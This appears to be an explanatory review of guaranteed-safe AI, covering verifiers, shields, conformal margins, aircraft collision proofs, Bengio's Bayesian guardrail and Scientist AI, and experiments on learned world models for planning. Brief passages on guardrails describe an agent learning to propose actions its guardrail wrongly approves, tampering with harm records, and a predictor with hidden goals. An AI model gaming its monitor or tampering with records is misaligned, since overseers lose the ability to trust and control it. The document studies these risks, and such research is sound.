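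*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails to, relative to the world model. The model should cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, and should overestimate the dangers where possible. The AI system can remain a black box if the verifier can check its outputs.

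Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no model. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, where LeCun's models probably belong. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physics. Level 5 also has no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds. A similar scale for specifications puts hand-written rules for limited properties at level 3 and a complete account of what people want at level 7.

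Uncertainty about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, this bound is about 99% for ten steps but only about 37% for a thousand. The proof does not establish the value of $\varepsilon$, which has to be justified separately.

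### A margin that holds until the floor is wet

Suppose the warehouse robot has to drive past shelves of glassware without crossing a line painted in front of them. Its engineers have established that its position after each step differs from the predicted one by at most 5 cm more than before. Over a plan of ten steps, the total error is therefore at most

$$10 \times 5 = 50 \text{ cm}.$$

If every position in the plan is at least 50 cm from the line, the robot cannot cross the line. This proof does not depend on how the planner found the plan.

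Now suppose someone mops the floor and the robot can slide up to 12 cm further off course at each step. By the fifth step, the total error could reach 60 cm and the robot could cross the line. Even a single slide of 12 cm could be enough, since nine ordinary errors of 5 cm would bring the total to 57 cm. The proof contains no mistake, but one of its assumptions is now false. The planner still uses the old model, so it finds that the plan satisfies every guardrail.

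The robot may still get past safely. If its usual error is only 1 cm and the errors partly cancel, it will stay well within the margin even if it slides once or twice. But its safety would then depend on luck and typical behaviour, and the proof was supposed to guarantee safety without relying on either.

### Shields and reachable sets

A shield blocks dangerous actions before an agent takes them. To build one, engineers write a model with a finite list of states and mark the forbidden ones. They then mark every state where each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeat this step until there are no more states to mark. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

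For example, suppose a robot can change its speed by 1 metre per second at the start of each second. From 3 metres per second, it needs $2 + 1 = 3$ metres to stop. If it is moving at that speed 2 metres from a staircase, it can no longer avoid falling, so the engineers mark this state. The shield lets the robot speed up from 2 to 3 metres per second only if it is at least 6 metres from the staircase, because it will travel 3 metres during the next second and 3 more while braking.

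Nils Jansen and colleagues (2020) extended shielding to actions with uncertain results. For each action, they calculate the lowest probability of disaster the agent can still achieve after taking it, and they block actions that are much riskier than the safest one. Both kinds of shield need a correct model of everything that affects safety, and an agent that can tell which state it is in. If a wet floor lengthens the robot's stopping distance from 3 metres to 5 but the model still uses 3 metres, the shield will allow speeds at which the robot cannot stop in time.

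Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a finite list of states may be too crude. Reachability analysis follows a whole region of states instead. The engineer starts with a set $R_0$ that contains every state the machine might be in, then calculates sets that satisfy

$$R_{k+1} \supseteq \{\, f(x, u_k, w) : x \in R_k,\ w \in W \,\},$$

where $f$ is the world model, $u_k$ is the command at step $k$ and $W$ contains every disturbance that the engineer considers possible. If none of these sets overlaps the forbidden region, the machine is safe for that many steps. The exact sets can have complicated shapes, so engineers usually enclose them in boxes or other simple shapes. This may cause false alarms, but it never makes a dangerous plan look safe, provided that $f$ and $W$ are right.

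The 50 cm margin comes from a simple reachability calculation for a system with a sensitivity $L$ of 1. If $L$ were 1.1, the possible error would grow to 80 cm after ten steps, so the margin would be too small even on a dry floor.

Engineers can also work backwards from the forbidden region to find every state from which some disturbance could force the machine into it. The standard method uses a grid, and the computation it requires grows rapidly with the number of variables. With a hundred grid points per variable, three variables require a million points and six require a trillion.

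### Planning with an error margin

Robust model predictive control leaves room for errors in the plan, as well as correcting for them after they happen as ordinary model predictive control does. The controller might plan to keep the robot 5 cm from the line at the first step, 10 cm at the second, and so on up to 50 cm at the tenth. These margins can make a task impossible. In a corridor with 90 cm to spare, the robot cannot keep 50 cm from both walls, so the controller finds no ten-step plan.

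One remedy is to add a rule that steers the robot back toward its planned path, so that the real path stays within a tube around the planned one. If the rule removes a fifth of the existing deviation at each step, the sensitivity $L$ falls to 0.8, and the deviation never exceeds $5/(1-0.8) = 25$ cm, however long the plan is. A margin of 25 cm is therefore enough at every step. The proof also requires a limit on where each plan may end, as in ordinary model predictive control.

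This method needs a correct limit on the error per step and wheels that can make the corrections. Both conditions can fail on a wet floor. If errors reach 12 cm per step, the limit on the deviation rises to 60 cm, and wheels that have lost their grip may not be able to steer back.

### Margins from past errors

For a learned model, engineers often cannot establish a hard limit on the error. Conformal prediction instead uses a limit taken from past errors. Suppose the engineers have recorded the robot's largest position error on each of 99 trips, and the 95th smallest of these errors is 30 cm. If the next trip is like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the trips. The chance that it is no larger than 30 cm is therefore at least 95%, and the robot can use 30 cm as its margin.

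This works with any model, because a worse model leads to a wider margin. But it requires the trips to be exchangeable, meaning their order doesn't affect the probabilities. If the past trips were all on dry floors and the next one is on a wet floor, the 95% no longer applies.

Even when the trips are exchangeable, the 95% is an average over all of them. If one trip in twenty crosses a wet floor, the robot could exceed its margin on every wet trip and still satisfy the guarantee. High reliability also takes a lot of data, since the engineers would need records of at least 999,999 trips to limit failures to one in a million.

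If the planner chooses different routes, the model may be less accurate on them, which would make its past errors unrepresentative. People may also change their behaviour in response to the robot. Lars Lindemann and colleagues (2023) used conformal prediction to plan robots' paths around pedestrians, but had to assume that the robot's movements did not affect how the pedestrians walked. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès (2021) removed the need for exchangeability by widening the margin after each failure and narrowing it after each success. However, their guarantee covers only the long-run share of failures, so a robot may fail many times before its margin is wide enough.

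### Filters for learned world models

Designers can use these methods to build a safety filter, which allows an agent's proposed action if it is safe and replaces it otherwise. This is harder when the agent sees through a camera and the danger, such as spilling the contents of a bag, is difficult to define in terms of positions and speeds. Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy (2025) therefore carried out reachability analysis in the internal representation of a learned world model, using a trained classifier to identify failures.

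Such a filter can predict accidents that a hand-written rule would miss, but the calculation no longer proves much about the real world, because the model and the specification both come from data and either may be wrong about a new situation. Junwon Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tried to reduce this risk by training several models and treating states where their predictions disagree too much as failures to avoid. They used conformal prediction to set the threshold.

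This caution conflicts with another of LeCun's recommendations. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says AI systems should learn to predict how reliable their predictions are. But he also says that an agent unsure what an action will do should take the action and observe the result, as infants do when they drop toys from a high chair. This is a good way to learn about gravity, but a robot that tried it while carrying glassware could break the glass, so an agent needs some other way to decide which experiments are safe.

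### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X is a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to prevent mid-air collisions. Its designers modelled encounters between aircraft as a decision problem with uncertain outcomes, calculated the expected penalty for each piece of advice in each situation, and stored the results in a large table. In flight, the system uses the table to decide whether to advise the pilot to climb or descend, and how fast.

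Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues (2015) proved when this advice is safe. Their specification was that two aircraft must never be both within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically. Their model assumed that the other aircraft keeps flying straight at a constant vertical speed and that the pilot follows the advice with at least a certain acceleration. For each kind of advice, they derived the positions and speeds from which it is safe and proved the result with the theorem prover KeYmaera. They also extended the proof to pilots who respond after a delay.

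A simplified calculation shows why the delay matters. Suppose two aircraft at the same height are approaching each other at 800 feet per second, and the system advises one of them to climb at 25 feet per second. If the pilot immediately accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared, gaining 100 feet takes about 5.6 seconds, so the advice has to come when the aircraft are at least 5,000 feet apart. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond, the required distance rises to about 9,000 feet. Advice given at 7,000 feet would therefore be safe if the pilot responded immediately, but not if the pilot took five seconds.

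Jeannin and colleagues then compared their results with a version of the actual table. In some situations the two conflicted, so a pilot who followed the advice could come too close to the other aircraft even if everyone behaved as the model assumed. Such a conflict is not necessarily a design error, because the system can change its advice a few seconds later, and sometimes no advice is safe. In later work, the group took follow-up advice into account and still found conflicts. Their theorem gave the developers a precise way to find questionable advice before ACAS X was in service, but it did not certify the system as safe.

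Research on ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, shows that a safety proof covers only the properties specified. Its table took up more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) tested ten properties of these networks, such as advising a sharp right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. They proved several of the properties and found an input that violated another.

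Most of these properties concerned single pieces of advice, but a collision results from a sequence of advice and movements. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) analysed what happens when an aircraft keeps following the networks' advice. They found collisions even with perfect sensors, instant responses and another aircraft that only flew straight. A network can satisfy every property on a list and still fail to prevent collisions if the list does not include preventing them.

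### Does the model have to be complete?

Two aircraft flying straight are easy to model, but Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that most of the world is not. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a verifier could work. Dickson doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees even with such rules. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection to proposals that rely on models of biology, pointing out that scientists do not know what much of human RNA does. He welcomes formally verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

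Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that predicting what will probably happen, even very accurately, is different from justifying confidence that a system will stay safe. The justification depends on assumptions, causal links and operating limits that often lie outside the world model. For instance, a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without showing how a car's safety would change if its own visibility got worse. In the warehouse, the 5 cm limit might exist only in an engineer's report, so the robot could not detect when it stopped applying.

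Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model only has to cover what matters to the specification. Proving that the robot stays behind a line doesn't require modeling the glassware or the warehouse's finances. This reply is convincing for narrow specifications. But as they acknowledge, a proof that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed model, because the effects of advice depend on many kinds of facts about the world.

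They also suggest that a model can be conservative. It can list everything a person might do, rather than predict what the person will do, and the verifier can check the system against the whole list. Suppose the model allows people to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and the robot needs 1.5 seconds to stop. The robot then has to keep 3 metres from everyone, plus its own stopping distance. With this margin, the robot may never move in a busy aisle, and the proof fails if somebody moves faster than 2 metres per second.

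Another of their arguments is that if AI systems can plan well enough to be seriously dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because an agent may know enough to carry out one harmful plan even when nobody knows enough to rule out every harmful plan. An agent with a poor model can also cause harm by accident.

Their most general reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Testing also relies on assumptions, since a self-driving car's million safe miles are weak evidence about the next million if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around it. But making an assumption explicit is useful only if someone checks whether it still holds.

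A monitor can do some of this checking while the system runs. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes a design with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, in which the proof covers all three together. In the warehouse, the monitor would compare the robot's measured position with the predicted one and switch to an emergency stop as soon as they differed by more than 5 cm.

Whether this is quick enough depends partly on when the first slide happens. Suppose the robot slides 12 cm on its first step and needs three more steps to stop, sliding up to 12 cm on each. It drifts at most 48 cm, just within its margin. But if the first slide comes on the fifth step, after four ordinary errors that the robot has not corrected, the total could reach 68 cm, beyond the margin. This kind of monitor detects a broken assumption only after it has broken, so the proof needs a new assumption about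 how large the errors can get before the backup takes effect.

LeCun replies that engineers make machines safe by improving them over time. He compares AI to jet engines, which became extremely reliable through decades of design, testing and correction. The comparison fits failures that people can notice and survive. After the first slide on a wet floor, engineers can measure how far the robot slides and widen the margin. The comparison fits less well where the first failure could be impossible to recover from, or where no one is recording the kind of harm that occurs. It is also hard to reconcile with the phrase "intrinsically safe", because a machine that needs decades of correction was not safe by construction at the start.

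Dalrymple and colleagues cite the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This supports their case for theory, though engineers presumably also learned a good deal from the collapses.

### Bounding harm when nobody knows the right model

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued that writing a mathematical formula for harm is "essentially impossible" wherever people and society are involved. He is one of Dalrymple's co-authors, but he himself proposes that a system keep many theories about the world, including about what counts as harm, and act cautiously when those theories differ.

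*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for estimating the risk of an action when one theory in a set is correct but it is unknown which. Rejecting every action that is too dangerous under even one theory would be at least as cautious as relying on the correct theory. But some theories are far less plausible than others, and treating them all equally would rule out almost every action. The method therefore ranks the theories by their probability given the evidence, and keeps a theory only if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk estimate among the remaining theories.

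Suppose four theories give these estimates for one action.

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% |
| B | 9% | 5% |
| C | 0.9% | 40% |
| D | 0.1% | 90% |

The probability-weighted average risk is 1.8%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, only A and B remain, and the method puts the risk at 5%. With $\alpha = 0.005$, C also remains, and the figure is 40%. With $\alpha = 0.0005$, all four remain, and it is 90%.

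The guarantee depends on $w$, the probability the system gave the true theory before seeing any evidence. If $\alpha < \delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is never excluded, so the estimate is never lower than the true risk. The proof resembles the argument that a gambler who makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying their money by 100. Similarly, the true theory's probability has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its initial value.

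Unlike shielding, this method does not require anyone to know which theory is true, but the true theory must be on the list, as in Cohen and Hutter's work on pessimistic agents. High confidence in safety again requires great caution. If $w$ is one in a thousand and $\delta$ is 1%, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00001, so even very improbable theories can block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent had 1,024 theories about what the arms paid, and the machine exploded if a payment was too high, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average risk. But the guarantee is weak at these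 values, because the theories started out equally likely and a 95% guarantee would need $\alpha$ below about 0.00005.

The experiments also included a guardrail that had access to the true theory and blocked any action with more than a 10% risk of death. Even with this guardrail, the agent often died, because a 10% risk per action means a 93% chance of dying within 25 actions.

The records of harm can be unreliable too. One theory might predict harm itself, while another predicts only whether someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, no evidence can distinguish the two theories, and an agent that relied on the second might not treat tampering with the records as harmful. If $\alpha$ is low enough, the method probably keeps both theories. The agent would then avoid the first act of tampering, if the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

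In practice, a neural network would have to estimate these probabilities, and its estimates could be wrong. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a clever enough agent, trained separately from its guardrail, could learn to propose exactly those actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. The same problem arises when a planner finds its model's mistakes. Bengio proposes training both the agent and the guardrail as one network and keeping the agent from optimising where the guardrail is uncertain.

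Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address the related worry that the predictor itself might have hidden goals. Their design, called Scientist AI, distinguishes between facts and things that people have said, and estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Nothing in its training rewards it for what happens as a result of its predictions. They prove that

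$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, and $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

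These numbers are only an illustration. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that $C$ is small because training gives no direct reward for doing so. The inequality is reassuring only to the extent that those arguments hold. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, the safety of agents that other people build around the predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, an honest predictor could still approve the robot's plan if the training data contained nothing about wet floors.

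### Where the programmes stand

Scientist AI had no working prototype when Bengio gave his interview. He planned to begin with a simple version that could serve as a guardrail for existing AI agents, though he expected it would not meet all the conditions of the proofs. A full-sized agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which his non-profit, LawZero, cannot afford on its own.

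Dalrymple's ideas became a British government research programme, Safeguarded AI, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). When it began in 2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had cancelled its plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

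Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, writes in her May 2026 account of the programme that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that help people and AI agents write and check proofs, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. There is a precedent in an earlier American military programme, where formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew.

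Software is a good place to start because the code supplies much of the model, although the proof still relies on assumptions about the hardware and the specification. Ammann hopes to move on to power grids, transport and medical devices, where the models must also describe physical surroundings that nobody designed.

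## Controlled experiments with learned world models

Proofs about a planner assume a limit on its model's errors. Experiments can measure the errors of a learned model and how often a planner that relies on it succeeds. In a simulator or laboratory, researchers can also change one component at a time, for example by replacing the learned model with a perfect one, to find out what causes a failure. But they choose the tasks and know in advance what counts as success, so the success rates are weak evidence of how the same agent would do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

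### How far ahead a model can guide a robot

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) studied world models for a simulated robot arm. Each model has an encoder, which turns a camera image into a long list of numbers, and a predictor, which predicts the next list from that one and an action. Other groups had already trained the five encoders (V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2, VideoPrism and DINOv2) on large collections of images or video. Alrasheed and colleagues left the encoders unchanged and trained a predictor for each on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Their main tests used sixteen tasks, three of which were not in the training data.

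To measure how far ahead a model is useful, they took moments from successful demonstrations by an expert program. At each moment, the model predicted the results of the expert's next five steps and of 100 random five-step sequences. The target was the state that the demonstration reached $L$ steps later. Each sequence $a$ received the score

$$J_L(a) = \min_{1 \le k \le 5}\left[1 - \cos\left(\hat z_k(a),\, z_L\right)\right],$$

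where $\hat z_k(a)$ is the predicted state after $k$ steps and $z_L$ is the encoded image of the target. The bracket is the cosine distance, which is small when two lists of numbers have similar proportions, so a low score means that the predicted path passes close to the target. The ranking counts as reliable if, on average, at most 10% of the random sequences score better than the expert's. The plannable range is the largest $L$ that passes, out of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20.

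On four tasks with doors and drawers, the range was ten steps for V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv2 and five for the other three encoders. The expert needed 16 to 53 steps to complete a task. For targets twenty steps ahead, 33% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's under V-JEPA 2.1, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the task was to close a drawer, 75% did, which is worse than chance.

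A predictor with 81 times as many parameters made more accurate predictions but had the same range. Training the predictor on its own outputs over five steps, so that it learned to handle its own errors, raised the range for V-JEPA 2.1 from five steps to ten. Training it over twenty steps did not increase the range further.

### The same failure with a perfect simulator

To test whether prediction errors were limiting the planner's performance, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator itself. The planner could save the current state, run a candidate sequence exactly, restore the state and try the next one. It scored each candidate by the true distance of the hand and object from a target taken from the expert's run. It completed 92% of episodes when targets were five steps ahead. When targets were twenty steps ahead and rollouts were still five steps long, it completed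 41%, compared with 40% using the learned model.

The simulator made no prediction errors, so the failure must come from the way the planner scored the rollouts. The planner used only the distance to the target to estimate what lay beyond the horizon, and that distance is a poor measure of how much work remains. A robot putting a cup on a shelf may first have to move its hand away from the shelf to pick up the cup, and the score penalises that detour. Five steps also change the distance to a remote target very little. In one task, the best candidate's score was 40% below the average when the target was five steps away, but only 3% below when it was twenty steps away.

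Changing the distance formula did not extend the range for any encoder. On three tasks where the planner had always failed, giving it ten times as many candidate plans still produced no successes in 60 episodes, because the score barely separated good plans from bad ones.

Longer rollouts helped. When the rollout covered all twenty steps to the target, the expert's sequence beat all 100 random ones in every trial. Errors still compounded, but a choice depends on the differences between alternatives, and these can also grow because different actions take the robot to increasingly different places. In another test, the model had to identify which of sixteen sequences the robot had actually carried out by comparing its predictions with the state the robot reached. It was right 60% of the time at two steps, 81% at five and 98% at twenty. Long rollouts were less useful for choosing between similar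 sequences. When the alternatives were slightly altered copies of the expert's actions, a quarter of them beat the original at twenty steps.

The gain carried over to control. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps away, extending the rollout from five steps to twenty raised success with the learned model from 17% to 37%. The longer rollout took four times the computation, but success was still 29% when the planner considered a quarter as many candidates to offset this. Success with the exact simulator rose more, from 4% to 55%. Prediction errors may explain part of that difference, though the simulator's planner also used a different score.

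### What replanning and nearby subgoals add

Engineers often keep rollouts short and rely on replanning to correct mistakes. Alrasheed and colleagues measured how much this helps with V-JEPA 2.1 on all sixteen tasks, running twenty episodes of each.

| Target | Rollout | Success with no new observations | Success when replanning after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the completed task | 5 steps | 23% | 30% |
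| Image of the completed task | 30 steps | 36% | 52% |
| Subgoals 5 steps ahead | 5 steps | — | 76% |

Replanning added only 7 percentage points with the short rollout and 16 with the long one. A new observation corrects the planner's estimate of where the robot is but leaves the score as misleading as before. The thirty-step rollouts used six times as much computation as the short ones. When both used equal computation, the thirty-step rollouts reached 47% with replanning, so most of their advantage remained.

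Nearby subgoals helped far more than anything else. Each one lay within the planner's rollout, so the planner no longer had to evaluate actions against a distant goal. The model's predictions mattered too, since an untrained predictor with the same kind of subgoals succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes in a smaller comparison. But the subgoals came from an expert's successful run through the same episode, and an agent facing a new task would have to find its own.

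With such subgoals, the planner could also act for several steps without a new observation. On four variants of its training tasks, its success rate stayed above 90% with up to ten steps between observations, but it failed with twenty-five.

Giving a planner fewer and better alternatives can also help. Alrasheed and colleagues used $\pi_0$, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into actions. Alone, $\pi_0$ completed 65% of episodes. When it proposed eight action sequences at each step and the world model picked the one it predicted would come closest to a nearby subgoal, success rose to 77%. On tasks with unfamiliar objects or movements, success stayed below 7% because the world model had only poor proposals to choose from.

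### Equal error, unequal decisions

The larger predictor made more accurate predictions but did not lead to better choices. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) isolated one way this can happen. An agent on a simulated 8-by-8 grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 moves. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task: the agent's position, the key's position, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a colour, a blinking light and two drifting objects, none of which affects anything.

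Wang and colleagues built 48 world models that follow the true rules but add random noise to each prediction, in different amounts for relevant and irrelevant numbers. The planner examined all 256 sequences of four moves and scored the resulting states with an exact table of their values. The total error was the average squared error over all twelve numbers and ten steps.

A model with noise only on the irrelevant numbers had a total error of 0.151 and succeeded 97% of the time, the same success rate as a model without noise. Another model, with most of its noise on the relevant numbers, had almost the same total error, 0.152, but succeeded only 37% of the time. A third had a total error of 1.864 but still succeeded 97% of the time, because all its noise was on irrelevant numbers.

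To measure decision-relevant error, Wang and colleagues weight each number by its importance:

$$\text{DRPE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2\right].$$

Here $s_{t,j}$ is the true value of number $j$ after $t$ steps, $\hat s_{t,j}$ is the prediction, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. With equal weights, this is the total error. For decision-relevant error, irrelevant numbers have zero weight, and each relevant number is weighted according to how much a change in it alters the value of the state. Among the 48 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.98 for decision-relevant error and −0.32 for total error, where −1 would mean that a larger error always went with less success. Giving all six relevant numbers the same weight worked just as well.

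Part of this result is true by construction, since the planner never reads the irrelevant numbers. The experiment is more informative about which relevant errors do harm. Noise with a standard deviation of up to a tenth of a grid cell did no harm, because the planner rounds positions to whole cells. At a quarter of a cell, success fell to 69%. The same noise did more damage when the planner looked further ahead, because errors had more steps in which to push a prediction into the wrong cell.

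Which prediction errors matter depends on the task. In a second task, the colour showed which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. An agent using a model with noise on the colour had succeeded 97% of the time when the colour meant nothing, but in this task it succeeded 82% of the time and walked into the hazard in 35 of 240 episodes. With similar noise on the blinking light instead, the agent still succeeded 97% of the time, although the model's total error was slightly higher.

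### Rare events and the limits of a better measure

An average error can hide a large error at a moment that matters, even if the average covers only relevant numbers. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on 12,000 random moves, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. The network's average error was small for every relevant number, including the one for carrying the key. But when the agent picked up the key, the network predicted a carrying value of 0.19, and the door opens only above 0.5. The door therefore stayed shut in every rollout, and the goal looked unreachable. The agent wandered back and forth on its own side of the wall and never succeeded, although the network's total error was no higher than that of noise models with which the agent succeeded 97% of the time.

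Giving pickups and door openings extra weight in training produced the highest success rate, 79% against 75% for ordinary training, though the difference is within the margin of error. Training only on the six relevant numbers produced the lowest decision-relevant error of any trained network but only 4% success, because the network's rollouts drifted away from anything it had seen in training. Neither measure of error reliably ranked the seven kinds of trained network by success rate, so the evidence for decision-relevant error comes almost entirely from the artificial noise models.

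Someone also has to know which features are relevant. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate relevance from data, but the estimates put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant features, and the resulting measure was no better than total error. Including even one irrelevant feature, the colour, weakened the correlation with success from −0.98 to −0.45. A designer can list the relevant features of a grid described by twelve numbers, but no such list exists for a robot's camera image.

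### More accurate models that planned worse

In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) found a more surprising gap between accuracy and planning when reproducing LeWorldModel, a world model that Lucas Maes and colleagues published in 2026. Singh rebuilt the model for its simplest test, in which a dot has to move between two rooms joined by a door, and compared three checkpoints (saved copies of a trained network) on the same fifty episodes. Two were Singh's own, from before and after correcting how the training data was handled, and the third was the one Maes and colleagues had released. A model that always predicted no movement would have a one-step error of 1.

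| Checkpoint | One-step error | Success, goal 25 frames ahead | Success, goal 100 frames ahead | Average final distance from the 100-frame goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 40.5 |
| Original release | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 122.5 |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 116.6 |
| Random moves | — | 18% | 0% | 111.1 |

More accurate models planned better for the nearer goals. For the distant goals, the least accurate model was by far the best. The other two ended up further from the goal on average than random moves did, although they reached some goals and random moves reached none. Increasing the number of moves from 50 to 150 raised the least accurate model's success rate to 80%, but raised the other two only to 14% and 26%.

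The accurate models tended to overshoot. Singh suggests that they may give the planner sharper differences between actions, so that it commits to the largest possible moves, but has not tested this. The overshooting could also come from a difference in input, since the accurate models used the last three frames and the inaccurate one used a single frame. Singh's comparison cannot separate these explanations because it has only three checkpoints, and each training configuration was run only once.

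The planner's horizon probably contributed. It planned five model steps ahead, each covering five frames, so the nearer goals lay at the end of the rollout and the distant ones far beyond it. Alrasheed and colleagues' planner failed under this condition even with a perfect simulator. The horizon does not explain why the least accurate model performed so much better.

The choice of goals can matter more than the choice of model. Using the original release, Singh replaced the goal 25 frames ahead with the target each recorded episode had been heading for. Success on the same fifty episodes fell from 84% to 8%, even though the planner was allowed three times as many moves.

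### Planning at two timescales

If a planner lacks nearby subgoals, a second world model might supply them. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta's FAIR laboratory and three academic partners, combines a step-by-step model with a coarser one whose steps each cover more time. The coarse model takes "macro-actions", each a short list of numbers that summarises a series of ordinary actions. A high-level planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the final goal. The first state on its predicted path becomes the subgoal for a low-level planner, which works out the ordinary actions needed to reach it.

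| Task | Success with one level | Success with two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot: pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Real robot: pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| Real robot: open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Simulation: push a T-shaped block, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Simulation: push a T-shaped block, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Simulation: hardest mazes | 44% | 83% |

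The robot, a Franka arm, received only one image of the finished task. The coarse model also reduced the compounding of prediction errors. The step-by-step model was more accurate up to a second ahead, but beyond a second and a half, one coarse prediction was more accurate than a chain of small ones. In the simulated tasks, the two-level planner performed as well as or better than the ordinary one with as little as a third of the computation.

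The subgoals seem to matter more than the reduction in error. When the researchers gave the one-level planner a picture of the arm grasping the object as an intermediate target, its success rose from 0% to 80% for both cup and box. Its world model had not changed, so its step-by-step predictions were already good enough. A one-level block-pushing model with slightly more parameters than the two-level system reached only 15% on the distant goals, so greater size does not explain the gains either. The gain in the mazes is less certain. In a separate comparison of model sizes, a one-level planner reached 63% in the hardest mazes, which would cut the gain from 39 points to 20.

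The coarse predictions lose detail, and many of the remaining failures on the real robot were near misses or errors in judging depth. Success still falls as tasks get longer.

### Predicting many steps at once

In *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address compounding errors with a model that predicts the next ten states in a single pass, so no predicted state becomes the input for the next. Each prediction depends only on the actions up to that point, and the network shares information from earlier steps with later ones internally before it produces any of the states. Beyond ten steps, the model has to chain blocks of predictions together, so errors can compound again from one block to the next.

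Feng and colleagues compared this design with the step-by-step LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks, using the same encoder for both. In the planning test, the agent made one plan of 50 actions and carried it out without making further observations. The table gives the number of episodes that ended at the goal.

| Task | Error over 15 steps: step by step | Error over 15 steps: parallel | Success: step by step | Success: parallel |
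|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cube | 0.046 | 0.027 | 29% | 39% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.185 | 0.095 | 28% | 29% |
| Two rooms | 0.271 | 0.116 | 50% | 55% |
| Reaching with a jointed arm | 0.027 | 0.001 | 64% | 97% |

Errors fell on every task, but the gains in success rate varied widely. Halving the error in block pushing raised the success rate by less than two percentage points. Planning was also 3.3 times faster on average, taking 375 milliseconds instead of 1,235. When Feng and colleagues applied the parallel method to a different world model, DINO-WM, it cut the error by 19% over five steps and 36% over twenty.

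The benefit depends on the planner. These results used a common planner that samples many plans and refines the best. With another planner, GRASP, the parallel model reached the target at some point in 39% of the jointed-arm episodes, compared with 81% for the step-by-step model.

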